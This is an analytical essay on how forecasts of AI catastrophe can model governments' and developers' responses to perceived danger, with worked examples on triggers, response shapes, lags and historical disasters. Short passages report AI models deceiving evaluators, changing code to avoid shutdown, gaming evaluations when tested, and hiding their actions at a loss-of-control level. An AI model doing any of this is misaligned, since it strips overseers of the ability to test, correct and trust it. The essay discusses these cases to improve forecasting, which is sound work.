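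AI forecasters also have far less evidence than climate and epidemic modelers. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that reliable comparisons between epidemic models need thousands of test points. Moore and colleagues had only eight years of opinion and price data, too little to determine most of their model's political settings. The public record of reactions to advanced AI is even shorter and contains no catastrophe to check forecasts against. Climate modelers could at least use Sweden's carbon tax to estimate how effective a policy would be, but AI forecasters have no comparable guide.

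The list of things a model has to include carries over best to AI forecasts. The climate results give good reason to ask whether a response lasts, whether it can backfire and whether people act on current harm or on where the trend is heading. If an AI company pauses for a month and then resumes at its old pace, its response is temporary, like turning down a thermostat. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, so a COVID-19 estimate of how quickly people respond to deaths is not a sound basis for predicting how a legislature will respond to a failed safety test.

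### When to use each

Fixed policy is better for comparing options. A government deciding between two licensing rules should model each rule as fixed, but should usually let other governments, companies and voters react. If it leaves out those reactions, it may choose a rule that, like the high carbon tax, works well only if nobody can vote against it.

Fixed policy is also good enough when the forecast ends before a response could take effect. A law that takes two years to pass makes no difference to a six-month forecast. Developers can act sooner, so a model with fixed legislation may still need to include their responses.

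A forecast of the overall probability of catastrophe over several years should model policy as responsive. Leaving out the response because the evidence is poor is the same as assuming it is zero, and the COVID-19 forecasts suggest that zero can be a bad estimate. But there is too little evidence about AI to justify relying on a single response function. The forecaster should run several, including one with no response and one in which the response makes matters worse, and publish the no-response figure next to the overall estimate. Readers who disagree about the likely political response can then substitute their own assumptions.

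## Choosing the trigger: perceived danger and how it departs from actual danger

Governments and developers can act only on the danger they perceive, so a responsive model needs a rule that turns actual danger into perceived danger. The simplest rule multiplies the hazard h by the share of it that people see, s:

perceived danger = s × h

At s = 1 people see the danger as it is, at s = 0 they see none of it, and above 1 they overestimate it. The modeler's choice of trigger largely determines s.

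In the five-year example, suppose the response r is ten times the perceived danger, capped at 1, with no lag. If people see all of the danger, r rises from 0.1 in the first year to 0.8 in the fourth and reaches 1 in the fifth. The five-year risk is then 10.9%. If they see none of the danger, the risk stays at 28.0%.

### Five candidate triggers

| Trigger | How early it comes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
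| Incidents | Late, after harm or a near miss | Dangers with no small failures beforehand, and harm that nobody reports or traces to AI |
| Capability scores | Early, often before release | Whether anyone will use the capability to do harm, and how well safeguards work |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Early, if developers test before they deploy | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the model hides |
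| Expert warnings | Possibly earliest, since an argument needs no event | Dangers the experts can't see or have reasons not to mention |
| Public concern | Usually late, after events and news coverage | Technical dangers without visible victims |

Large incidents may come too late to serve as the trigger in a five-year forecast. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts thought such an event, if it occurs, was as likely to come after 2035 as before. A model that uses this event as its trigger would produce no response in most five-year runs.

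Smaller incidents come sooner, but records of them are incomplete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 with one estimate of the worldwide cost, about $500 billion a year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The two figures aren't directly comparable because the worldwide one includes spending on defense, but a trigger based on reported losses would still understate the harm.

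Capability measures can trigger a response before any harm occurs. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six possible future capabilities that developers or governments could prepare for and make commitments about in advance. Several companies now publish such thresholds, but Anterola and colleagues found that they differ substantially and often depend on internal tests that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model could cross one and not the other. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to support any numerical minimum standard.

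Companies can also move their thresholds. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its safety policy in February 2026 but still tests for cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic also narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. A modeler who uses a company's current threshold for all five years assumes that competition won't change it.

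Expert warnings are less credible because many of the experts work for companies that sell AI. Axios noted that labs had warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business grew. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took Anthropic's decision to withhold the model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others argued that such voluntary restraint replaces government action. The same warning could therefore raise perceived danger and still make regulation less likely.

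The general public put the chance of a major harm event at 35%, while experts put it at 62%. A model driven by public concern would therefore start from a lower level of perceived danger than one driven by expert opinion, although the experts could be wrong.

### Why people miss danger

People get used to warning signs that arrive gradually. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, describes AI models that have deceived evaluators or changed code to avoid shutdown in research settings. Similar behavior has appeared in products, where people often dismiss it as "glitches". The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* adds that institutions tend to discount evidence when acting on it early would be costly or seem alarmist.

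*AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute's report, proposes a scale with five levels of severity. At Level 3, several warning signs may be present, but people can still correct the problem. At Level 4, they may be losing that ability and the system may be hiding what it does, so a trigger set there would depend on evidence that the AI may be concealing. The report also separates behaviors that would in theory suggest a loss of control from documented cases of them. This distinction is useful to a modeler because only documented cases can serve as a trigger.

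Memory of an incident also fades. In the five-year example, suppose people see nothing in the first year, an incident reveals the full danger in the second, and the share of the danger they see then halves every year. The hazard doubles as the share halves, so perceived danger stays at 2% and the response at r = 0.2. The five-year risk is 24.0%. Someone watching only the policy would not see that the hazard had grown eightfold since the incident.

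Partisanship can give two groups different perceptions of the same event. Suppose one party sees all of the danger and the other sees none. If policy follows the average of their perceptions, the risk is 16.3%. If a law needs both parties' agreement, policy follows the party that sees no danger, and the risk is 28.0%. The modeler has to decide whose perception determines policy, which an opinion poll won't show.

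People may also blame the wrong cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was misuse all along, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Perceived danger would rise sharply, but the response would speed up development. The page argues that any warning disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI than the one that could kill everyone, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and give people time to react. That argument is strongest for an AI already able to take over. It gives less reason to dismiss earlier failures, such as the deception the Institute describes, which might persuade people of the danger before such an AI exists.

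Secrecy delays perception even when everyone interprets the evidence correctly. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), other companies can observe a developer's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. The hazard in the five-year example doubles every year, so if people always see it a year late, they perceive half its current level.

Developers may also keep quiet about what they find. Ding's model has a laboratory with verified evidence that a capability is dangerous. Publishing it helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is making progress, and the rival may speed up. The laboratory publishes if the cost of doing so is less than

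b − K × x

where b is the benefit of publishing, K is the loss if the rival speeds up and x is the probability that it does. An advanced laboratory has a larger K because it has a more valuable lead to lose. To take invented numbers, let b = 3 and x = 1, and let publishing costs be spread evenly from 0 to 6. A laboratory with K = 1 publishes a third of its findings, while a more advanced one with K = 2 publishes a sixth. A trigger that counts published warnings would therefore miss more of the findings from the most advanced projects, where Ding assumes that dangerous capabilities are more common.

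Tests can also miss danger if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, a summary of a meeting of over 300 researchers, describes evidence that frontier models already game evaluations. If more capable models are better at gaming them, s falls as the hazard rises. A modeler who estimates s from today's models will then overestimate the later response.

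### Two labs with private warnings

People who hold good evidence may still fail to act on it if they are competing. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two labs, each with its own early warning system. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's behavior depends on its history as well as on current conditions. Labs that are already racing fear losing their position, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting. They then don't work together on safety even after a compelling warning. In the five-year example, labs that respond only to a perceived danger above 20% never respond, because the hazard peaks at 16%. The risk is 28.0% even if they see all of the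 danger, so better tests would not lower it.

Sharing evidence may do little to change a rival's estimate of the danger, because a lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to share only the most alarming results. Suppose a lab runs ten tests on a model, each with a 50% chance of an alarming result if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. The rival initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. One alarming result from a randomly chosen test would raise this to 56%. But if the lab runs all ten tests and shows one alarming result whenever it has any, it will show one for 65% of safe models and nearly all dangerous ones. A rival that knows this raises its estimate only to 28%.

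The evidence is genuine in both cases, and the rival distrusts only how the lab selected it. In this example, disclosing every result would solve the problem if the rival could confirm that the lab had left nothing out. The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. A lab that is far ahead may find it hardest to give a credible warning, because its competitors don't yet have a comparable model to test.

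### Alarm about small dangers

People can also overestimate a danger. If they perceive ten times the actual hazard in the five-year example, the response is at full strength from the first year and the risk falls to 6.1%. Overestimation looks like an improvement in this model because the model includes only the risk of catastrophe and leaves out the downsides of the response.

A modeler can correct part of this by letting false alarms affect later perception. If people respond at full strength for two years, decide they overreacted, and ignore the danger for the next three, the five-year risk is 26.3%. That is much closer to the risk with no response than to the 10.9% risk with accurate perception.

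A false alarm can be dangerous if it sets off a hostile response. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks during the Cold War and brought the world close to nuclear war. A false report that a rival country is about to build a decisive AI system could similarly prompt a race or an attack, so a more sensitive trigger isn't always safer.

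### An incident is both bad news and a reason for caution

A warning shot is evidence that the technology is more dangerous than people thought, which raises the estimate of risk, but it may also make people more careful, which lowers the risk. Forecasters who give a single probability of catastrophe after an incident combine the two effects.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts worried about AI and skeptical superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) how various events would change their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. One was an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030. An event would qualify if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

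Only five experts answered this question. On average, they gave the event a 37% chance and said it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.9. Multiplying the whole expert group's average estimate of about 17% by 1.9 gives 32%.

The superforecasters' average multiplier was 13.4, almost entirely because one person raised an estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven, on average, didn't change theirs. Because the samples were small, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how informative the events were.

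When the study appeared on an online forum, a reader asked why a warning shot would raise the risk if it might also galvanize leaders and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, offered three explanations:

- Very few experts had answered, so the number could be unreliable.
- Experts might expect this particular kind of warning shot to provoke little useful reaction, or think it especially hard to recover from.
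- In a separate study, a similar group of worried participants had considered warning shots that killed many people or did great damage. Those events lowered their estimates, mostly because of the reaction they expected.

A hypothetical calculation shows how an incident can be evidence of greater danger and still save lives. Suppose the hazards in the five-year example are equally likely to be right or ten times too high. Before the first year, a serious incident has an 80% chance of happening if the hazards are right and a 20% chance if they are too high. The chance that the hazards are right therefore rises to 80% after an incident and falls to 20% without one.

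If nobody responds, the five-year risk is 23.0% after an incident and 8.1% without one. If an incident leads to a half-strength response in every year, the risk after an incident falls to 14.4%. News of an incident still raises the forecast, because the forecast before anyone knew whether one would occur was 11.2%, the average of 14.4% and 8.1%. With a full-strength response, the risk after an incident would be only 5.0%, so news of one would lower the forecast.

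The experts' multiplier of 1.9 is therefore compatible with a helpful response that only partly offsets the bad news. A modeler who multiplies the risk by 1.9 and then subtracts the effect of new regulation may count that regulation twice, because the experts may already have allowed for it. It is better to ask the experts for two estimates, one that assumes policy stays the same after the incident and one that includes the reaction they expect.

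### Why averaging perception first is misleading

If there is an even chance that people will see all of the danger or none of it, the risk in the five-year example is the average of 10.9% and 28.0%, or 19.5%. A modeler who doesn't know which will happen, and so assumes that people see half of the danger, would underestimate the risk at 16.3%. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Remaining hazard | All seen | None seen | Average of the two | Half seen |
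|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.92% | 1% | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Year 2 | 1.68% | 2% | 1.84% | 1.84% |
| Year 3 | 2.72% | 4% | 3.36% | 3.36% |
| Year 4 | 2.88% | 8% | 5.44% | 5.44% |
| Year 5 | 3.20% | 16% | 9.60% | 5.76% |
| **Five-year risk** | **10.9%** | **28.0%** | **19.5%** | **16.3%** |

The last two columns match until the fifth year, when the response reaches its maximum. People who see half of the danger already respond at r = 0.8. Seeing all of it would double the response to 1.6, but r can't go above 1. Seeing the first half of the danger removes 10.2 percentage points of hazard that year, and seeing the second half removes only another 2.6. A modeler who averages perception first gives every possible future a nearly full-strength response in the most dangerous year, even though half of those futures should have none.

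The 16.3% is correct if people see half of the danger, for instance because developers publish some of their test results and keep the rest secret. If the modeler is unsure what people will see, it is safer to run the model separately for each possibility and average the final risks. The direction of the error depends on the shape of the response, and it can reverse if the response starts only above a threshold.

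Averaging at the end also shows that, in the even-chance case, about 72% of the risk comes from futures in which nobody sees the danger. Raising the chance of such a future by ten percentage points adds 1.7 points to the five-year risk.

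## Choosing the shape of the response: thresholds, slopes, delays and limits

Once a model has a figure for perceived danger, it needs a response function. Most of the calculations so far used a straight line, in which the response doubles whenever perceived danger doubles. Other rules are just as easy to write down, but they reflect different assumptions about politics.

### Five basic forms

In this table, p is perceived danger, p* is a threshold, R is the strength of a response that arrives all at once, and a, b and k are constants that the modeler chooses or estimates.

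| Form | Rule | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Step | r = 0 if p is below p*, otherwise r = R | Nothing happens until danger reaches the threshold |
| Linear | r = a × p | Each extra point of danger adds the same amount of response |
| Logistic | r = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (p − p*))) | The response climbs fastest around p*, where it reaches half strength, and then levels off |
| Power law | r = a × p^b | Doubling the danger multiplies the response by 2^b |
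| Yearly chance of a law | r = 0 until a law passes, then r = R | More danger makes the law more likely to pass each year |

A step suits a rule written down in advance. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, a model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger evaluations, safeguards and security. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls such a threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can need different treatment if, say, people can already get a substitute for one of them. The forecast also depends heavily on where the threshold is. In the five-year example, the total risk is 8.3% if a full-strength response starts at a hazard of 4%, 11.3% if it starts at 8%, and 17.1% if it starts at 16%.

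A model can represent a graduated response as a series of small steps. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator whose options range from asking companies for voluntary pledges to imposing financial penalties. In the rule-based version, the regulator has incident-rate thresholds and must wait before using the same measure again: three months for voluntary pledges, eight for audits and ten for penalties. Only emergency investigations have no waiting period. If danger doubles every year, it grows by nearly 60% during the eight-month wait between audits.

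Linear responses resemble bank capital rules, which require banks to hold more capital if they own riskier assets. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI that companies use internally, in which riskier deployments would need proportionally more testing, time and independent audits. One reason to prefer this to a sharp threshold is that companies can game a threshold, for instance by keeping a test score just below it. Because this is a policy recommendation, it gives little evidence about what governments will do.

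*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects to linear thinking about AI regulation in general, arguing that small rule changes can have very large effects while big interventions achieve little, partly because companies reorganize around the rules. In the five-year example, this criticism applies mainly to the assumption that a half-strength response removes half as much hazard as a full-strength one. A modeler could accept the criticism and still have governments respond in proportion to the danger.

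The logistic curve is a compromise between a step and a slope. The parameter k sets its steepness, from a gentle slope when k is small to almost a step when k is large. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, uses the curve to model an institution that punishes rule-breaking, because it is standard in a branch of game theory, it has convenient mathematical properties, and many institutions tolerate minor violations but enforce the rules once violations pass a critical level. Only the third reason is about how institutions behave. A logistic response never falls quite to zero, so the model has a little regulation even when nobody perceives any danger.

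*Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (Shu and Fu, 2023) models a forest threatened by warming. People's willingness to protect the forest follows a logistic curve, rising as the warming they expect approaches a critical temperature. The forest usually survived when that temperature was low, but when it was high, people often acted too late to save the forest. The outcome also depended on the background temperature and the initial amount of forest.

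The power law is mostly a convenience, since a single exponent, b, controls how steeply the response rises. If b is below 1, doubling the danger less than doubles the response, as might happen if people get used to bad news or governments have other priorities. If b is above 1, the response starts weak and accelerates, as might happen if each new supporter of regulation makes it easier for others to join.

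A similar exponent appears in the COVID-19 model of Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*. People reduce contact as daily deaths rise, which divides transmission by

1 + (deaths / critical deaths)^k

At the critical level of deaths, transmission halves. Far below that level, the share of transmission that caution removes roughly follows a power law with exponent k, and far above it the share levels off near 100%. Weitz and colleagues ran the model with k at 1, 2 and 4. At higher values of k, people responded less to deaths below the critical level and more to deaths above it.

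The last form treats legislation as an event with some chance of happening each year. Punctuated equilibrium theory, from political science, describes long periods in which policy hardly changes, broken by short bursts of large change. This form fits that pattern better than a smooth curve does. Most research on the theory covers Western democracies, so the theory is a weaker guide to how China would respond.

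Suppose the chance that a full-strength law passes is 10% in the first year of the five-year example and doubles with the hazard, to 20%, 40%, 80% and then certainty. The average risk is 9.6%, but the risk ranges from 6.1% if the law passes in the first year to 17.1% if it passes in the fifth. A first year without a law would be weak evidence about whether these chances are right, because its probability is 90% under this rule and would be 95% if every chance were half as large. Halving the chances would raise the average risk to 14.7%.

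### One observation, three forecasts

Suppose forecasters have seen only one response to danger, with r = 0.1 when the perceived danger was 1%. Many power laws pass through this point:

r = 0.1 × (perceived danger / 1%)^b, up to a maximum of 1

As before, let effectiveness be 0.8, and let people see all of the danger. With b = 2, the five years look like this:

| Year | Untreated hazard | r | Share of hazard left | Remaining hazard |
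|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.36% |
| 3 | 4% | 1 (the formula gives 1.6) | 0.20 | 0.80% |
| 4 | 8% | 1 | 0.20 | 1.60% |
| 5 | 16% | 1 | 0.20 | 3.20% |

The five-year risk is

1 − (0.9908 × 0.9864 × 0.992 × 0.984 × 0.968) = 1 − 0.923 = 7.7%

The same calculation for other exponents, with and without a one-year lag, gives these results:

| b | r in years 1 to 5, no lag | Risk, no lag | Risk, one-year lag |
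|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40 | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 1.00 | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.40, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 7.7% | 9.9% |

Without a lag, the highest risk is almost three times the lowest, although all three forecasters agree about the technology, the effectiveness of regulation and everything that has happened so far. The shape of the response also had a large effect on the results of the Climate Social Model.

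More data from the past would barely help to tell the three rules apart. When the hazard was 0.5%, they would have given r = 0.07, 0.05 and 0.025. Distinguishing these values would require measuring the strength of regulation to within a few hundredths of its maximum, and nobody has a scale that precise. The second year would be more informative, with responses of 0.14, 0.2 and 0.4, and by the third year the difference would be obvious. But by then the forecasters would have only two years left to use what they had learned.

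Changing the form of the response causes similar disagreement between forecasts. A logistic curve through the same point gives a risk of 9.8% if its midpoint is at a hazard of 4%, and 16.2% if its midpoint is at a hazard of 10%.

The only observation comes from the safest year, but most of the risk comes from the last two. If the only observation were instead that r is 0.5 at a hazard of 16%, the exponent would matter much less. The risk would be 19.7% for b = 0.5, 20.8% for b = 1 and 21.8% for b = 2. A higher exponent now gives a higher risk, reversing the earlier order, because a steeper curve through a point at the top of the hazard range must be lower everywhere else. A high exponent is therefore optimistic only if the modeler fits the curve to a time when danger was low, as anyone fitting it to AI policy today probably has to.

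### Lag

The lagged figures in the table assume that each year's response depends on the previous year's hazard, so the first year's response depends on the year 0 hazard of 0.5%. Because the hazard doubles every year, a one-year lag has the same effect as seeing half of the current hazard. The lagged risk for b = 1 is therefore the same 16.3% as in the previous section.

More generally, if danger doubles every D years, a lag of L years means that the response is based on a share

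2^(−L/D)

of the current danger. If danger doubled every six months, a one-year lag would be equivalent to seeing only a quarter of it. The equivalence holds only while danger grows at a steady rate. If danger stopped growing, a lagged response would catch up within a year, but people who see half of the danger would go on underreacting.

The lag adds the most risk under the linear rule, at 5.4 percentage points. It adds 2.0 points when b = 0.5, because that response is weak even without the lag, and 2.3 points when b = 2, because that response still reaches full strength by the fourth year.

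Mehta suggests that regulators measure risk over a period tied to the doubling time of AI capabilities, which Mehta puts at between a few weeks and a few quarters. Regulators could also combine two triggers. Slower measures of accumulated risk would set the normal requirements, and a dangerous result on a capability test could tighten them immediately. In the five-year example with a linear response and a one-year lag, adding a test that triggers a full-strength response as soon as the hazard reaches 8% lowers the risk from 16.3% to 10.5%, slightly below the risk with a linear response and no lag. This assumes that the test works and that governments act on it at once.

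Reporting rules can also shorten the lag. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, the write-up of the AI Safety Camp model by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, notes that transparency bills could be important if they help governments respond to incidents faster, even though the bills may seem too weak to matter.

A lag can also make a system swing back and forth. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, people reacted to deaths, which came well after infections, so they stayed careless while infections rose and careful after infections had fallen. This produced waves, which grew larger as the delay between hospital admission and death increased from 7 to 28 days.

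Itkin found that, with everything else equal, doubling the sharpness k of a response halves the longest delay the system can have before it starts to oscillate. Itkin then simulated 240 agents who could follow the rules or break them. When agents broke the rules whenever enforcement looked weak, the system was stable without a delay, but 96% of runs had large swings once the delay reached eight steps or more. Agents whose behavior didn't depend on enforcement caused no such swings at any delay. Itkin describes the underlying equations as "a caricature, not a forecast", but they show what a modeler has to include to get this effect. A model in which companies speed up during quiet periods could oscillate. The five-year example can't, because its untreated hazard doubles every year regardless of what anyone did the year before.

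### Ceiling

Every response has a limit. A regulator has only so many inspectors, and once it has stopped all frontier training, it can't stop any more. In the five-year example, this limit is r = 1, but political opposition might keep the response well below that.

If r can't exceed 0.5, the risk is 21.4% for b = 0.5, 18.4% for b = 1 and 17.9% for b = 2. The cap doesn't change the first figure, because that response never exceeds 0.4. It raises the other two so much that the exponent hardly matters. A forecaster who is confident that regulation will stay weak can therefore spend less time on the shape of the curve and more on estimating its maximum.

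The forecast also depends on how the response approaches its limit. The linear rule rises steadily and stops abruptly at 1, whereas the formula of Weitz and colleagues levels off gradually. With k = 1 and a critical level of 9%, their formula gives the same r = 0.1 as the linear rule at a hazard of 1%, but only 0.47 at 8% and 0.64 at 16%. The resulting five-year risk is 17.3%, compared with 10.9% for the linear rule. A gradual limit makes sense if each further restriction meets more resistance than the last, while an abrupt one fits a legal power that a government can use fully or not at all.

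### Decay and ratchets

People lose interest in a danger, and governments repeal rules. Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, put both a ceiling and decay into one equation for public awareness A, which runs from 0 to 1:

rate of change of A = ρ × I × (1 − A) − ω × A

Here I is the share of people infected, ρ is how strongly awareness responds to infections and ω is the rate of fatigue. The factor 1 − A is the ceiling, since it leaves less room for awareness to rise as more people become concerned. The last term is the decay. If infections stay constant, awareness settles where the two terms are equal:

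A = I / (I + ω/ρ)

For a given share of people infected, the long-run level of awareness depends only on the ratio of fatigue (ω) to response (ρ). Mohammed and Alsammani's standard values are ρ = 0.5 and ω = 0.01 per day, so ω/ρ is 0.02. With 2% of people infected, awareness settles at one half. If fatigue doubles, it settles at one third, but if the response doubles as well, it returns to one half.

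This result is less useful for AI, because awareness never settles if the danger keeps doubling. Two publics with the same ratio of ρ to ω could then behave very differently. If ρ and ω were both ten times smaller, awareness would approach the same level ten times more slowly and would lag behind a fast-growing danger.

There is some evidence from the pandemic that people tire of being cautious. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with phone-based data on people's movements in 17 US states. Their basic model predicted that people would stay cautious until deaths peaked, but in every state except New York and Washington, people started moving around more before the peak. Adding fatigue to the model could explain this pattern, though other causes are possible.

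A *ratchet* is the opposite assumption, that rules stay in place once someone has made them. One formula covers both cases. Let f(p) be the response that current perceived danger would produce by itself, and let d be the share of last year's response that survives:

r this year = the larger of f(p) and d × (r last year)

With d = 1 the response is a full ratchet, and with d = 0 it has no memory. Suppose an incident in the third year of the five-year example brings a full-strength response, and people see no danger in the other years. The five-year risk is then 8.3% with a full ratchet, 20.1% if half of the response survives each year, and 25.6% if none survives. When perceived danger rises every year, as in the comparison of exponents, d makes no difference because the response would not fall even without a ratchet.

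US state referendums provide good evidence for a ratchet. Comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed approximates a randomized experiment. Among more than 800 state policies put to close votes since 1900, passing a measure made the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later.

AI rules may be easier to undo. Mehta notes that the US government revoked its 2023 executive order on AI, and that a later order and action plan took a more deregulatory approach. Even established rules can weaken. In 2023, US authorities tightened their process for choosing which financial institutions are important enough to need extra supervision, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

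A rule's success can weaken it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that governments may relax rules after a period without accidents, even if they were only lucky, and that countries may do so to gain an advantage over stricter rivals. A period without accidents looks the same whether luck or the rules prevented them. A modeler can represent this by lowering d after each year without an incident. For AI, a reasonable starting point is a d close to 1 for statutes and a lower d for voluntary commitments and executive orders.

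### Whether restraint can keep up with growth

In the five-year example, the danger grows at the same rate whatever the response. The AI Safety Camp team built a small model in which restraint slows the growth itself. It has a capacity C, such as AI capability, and a limiter L, such as the total restraint that regulation applies. Capacity grows in proportion to the gap between them, and so does restraint, as people react to the gap. The simplest equations of this kind are:

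growth rate of C = g × (C − L)

growth rate of L = c × (C − L)

Here g is how fast capability accelerates, and c is how fast people convert the gap into new restraint. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the growth rate of the gap:

growth rate of (C − L) = (g − c) × (C − L)

The gap therefore grows exponentially if g is larger than c, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks toward zero if c is larger. Capability then grows exponentially in the first case, grows linearly in the second, and levels off in the third. This matches the simulations by WillPetillo and colleagues, in which growth stops only if c/g is greater than 1, and the other settings affect only the timing and the final level of capability.

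That final level can still be very high. Suppose capability starts at 1 with no restraint. If c is twice g, capability levels off at 2, but if c is only 10% larger than g, it levels off at 11. If AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 5, society stops the growth too late in the second case.

Restraint that fails this test can still delay advances in capability. Without restraint, capability that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. With c at half of g, it reaches 63 after ten years, a level it would have reached in about six years without restraint.

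The model leaves out most of the complications in this section. Restraint has no ceiling and never decays, and g stays constant even though AI may speed up its own development. The equations also require capability and restraint to be measured on the same scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which defines a similar gap between AI capability and human control, warns that such equations are not evidence that capability is outpacing control. Showing that would take real measurements. The direction of the gap also doesn't settle whether people are safe, because a small gap can widen for a while without becoming dangerous, and a large one can be dangerous even while it shrinks.

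The most serious omission is probably the lag. If restraint responds to the gap as it was some time ago, having c larger than g is no longer enough to make the gap settle down. The lag must also be shorter than 1/g, however strongly people react. If unrestrained capability doubles every year, g is about 0.69 and this limit is about 17 months. When c is twice g, the longest workable lag is about ten and a half months. It falls to seven and a half when c is three times g, because a stronger reaction to old information overcorrects by more.

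## Estimating the response from disasters in other fields

For decades, political scientists have studied responses to oil spills, plane crashes and mass shootings. Because the record for AI is short, a modeler can use these studies to estimate how often a disaster leads to a new law and how long that law takes to pass.

### Focusing events and policy windows

A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and may lead to new policy. The political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term after interviewing people in US health and transportation policy. Kingdon divided policymaking into three mostly independent "streams", which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should fix. In the policy stream, experts work out possible solutions. The politics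 stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. A *policy window* opens when someone can attach a ready solution to a recognized problem while the politics are favorable.

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, even for a policymaker's personal experience. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) restricts the term to events that happen at a particular time and place. A *potential* focusing event is rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until they have seen what followed, so a forecaster should count all the potential events, including those that had no effect.

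Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed punctuated equilibrium theory, attribute bursts of policy change to shifts in attention. In their account, a small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls policy on a subject and prefers to keep it as it is. When more people start paying attention, they are usually critical, and their attention can break the group's control.

These theories predict that an event is most likely to change the law if a solution already exists and the politics favor it. Several events close together should have more effect than one, because a single plane crash can look like a fluke. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) adds that the response depends on how severe the harm is, whether there are clear villains and victims, and whether people feel the same thing could happen to them. The opportunity for change passes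 quickly, so opponents try to slow the debate until people start thinking about costs. None of this gives a probability that the law will change, and Birkland stresses that an event may change nothing.

### Eight cases

The table lists eight well-known disasters and the main US response to each. The lag is the time from the disaster to the passage of a law.

| Event | Main response | Lag | Durability |
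|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects (withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961) | 1962 law requiring proof that new drugs work | 11 months | Still in force |
| Fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River, June 1969 | Clean Water Act, 1972 | 3 years 4 months | Still in force |
| Toxic waste at Love Canal, in the national news from August 1978 | Superfund law on cleaning up waste sites, 1980 | 2 years 4 months | Still in force, but its main taxes on industry lapsed for over 25 years |
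| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 1979 | New rules from the existing regulator, no major law | Months, for the first rules | Lasting |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | 17 months | Still in force |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Patriot Act, 2001 | 6 weeks | Some surveillance powers lapsed in 2020 |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | No major federal gun law until 2022 | 9½ years | Too recent to judge |
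| COVID-19 pandemic, from early 2020 | Little new control of the riskiest virus research by August 2025 | None after 5 years | – |

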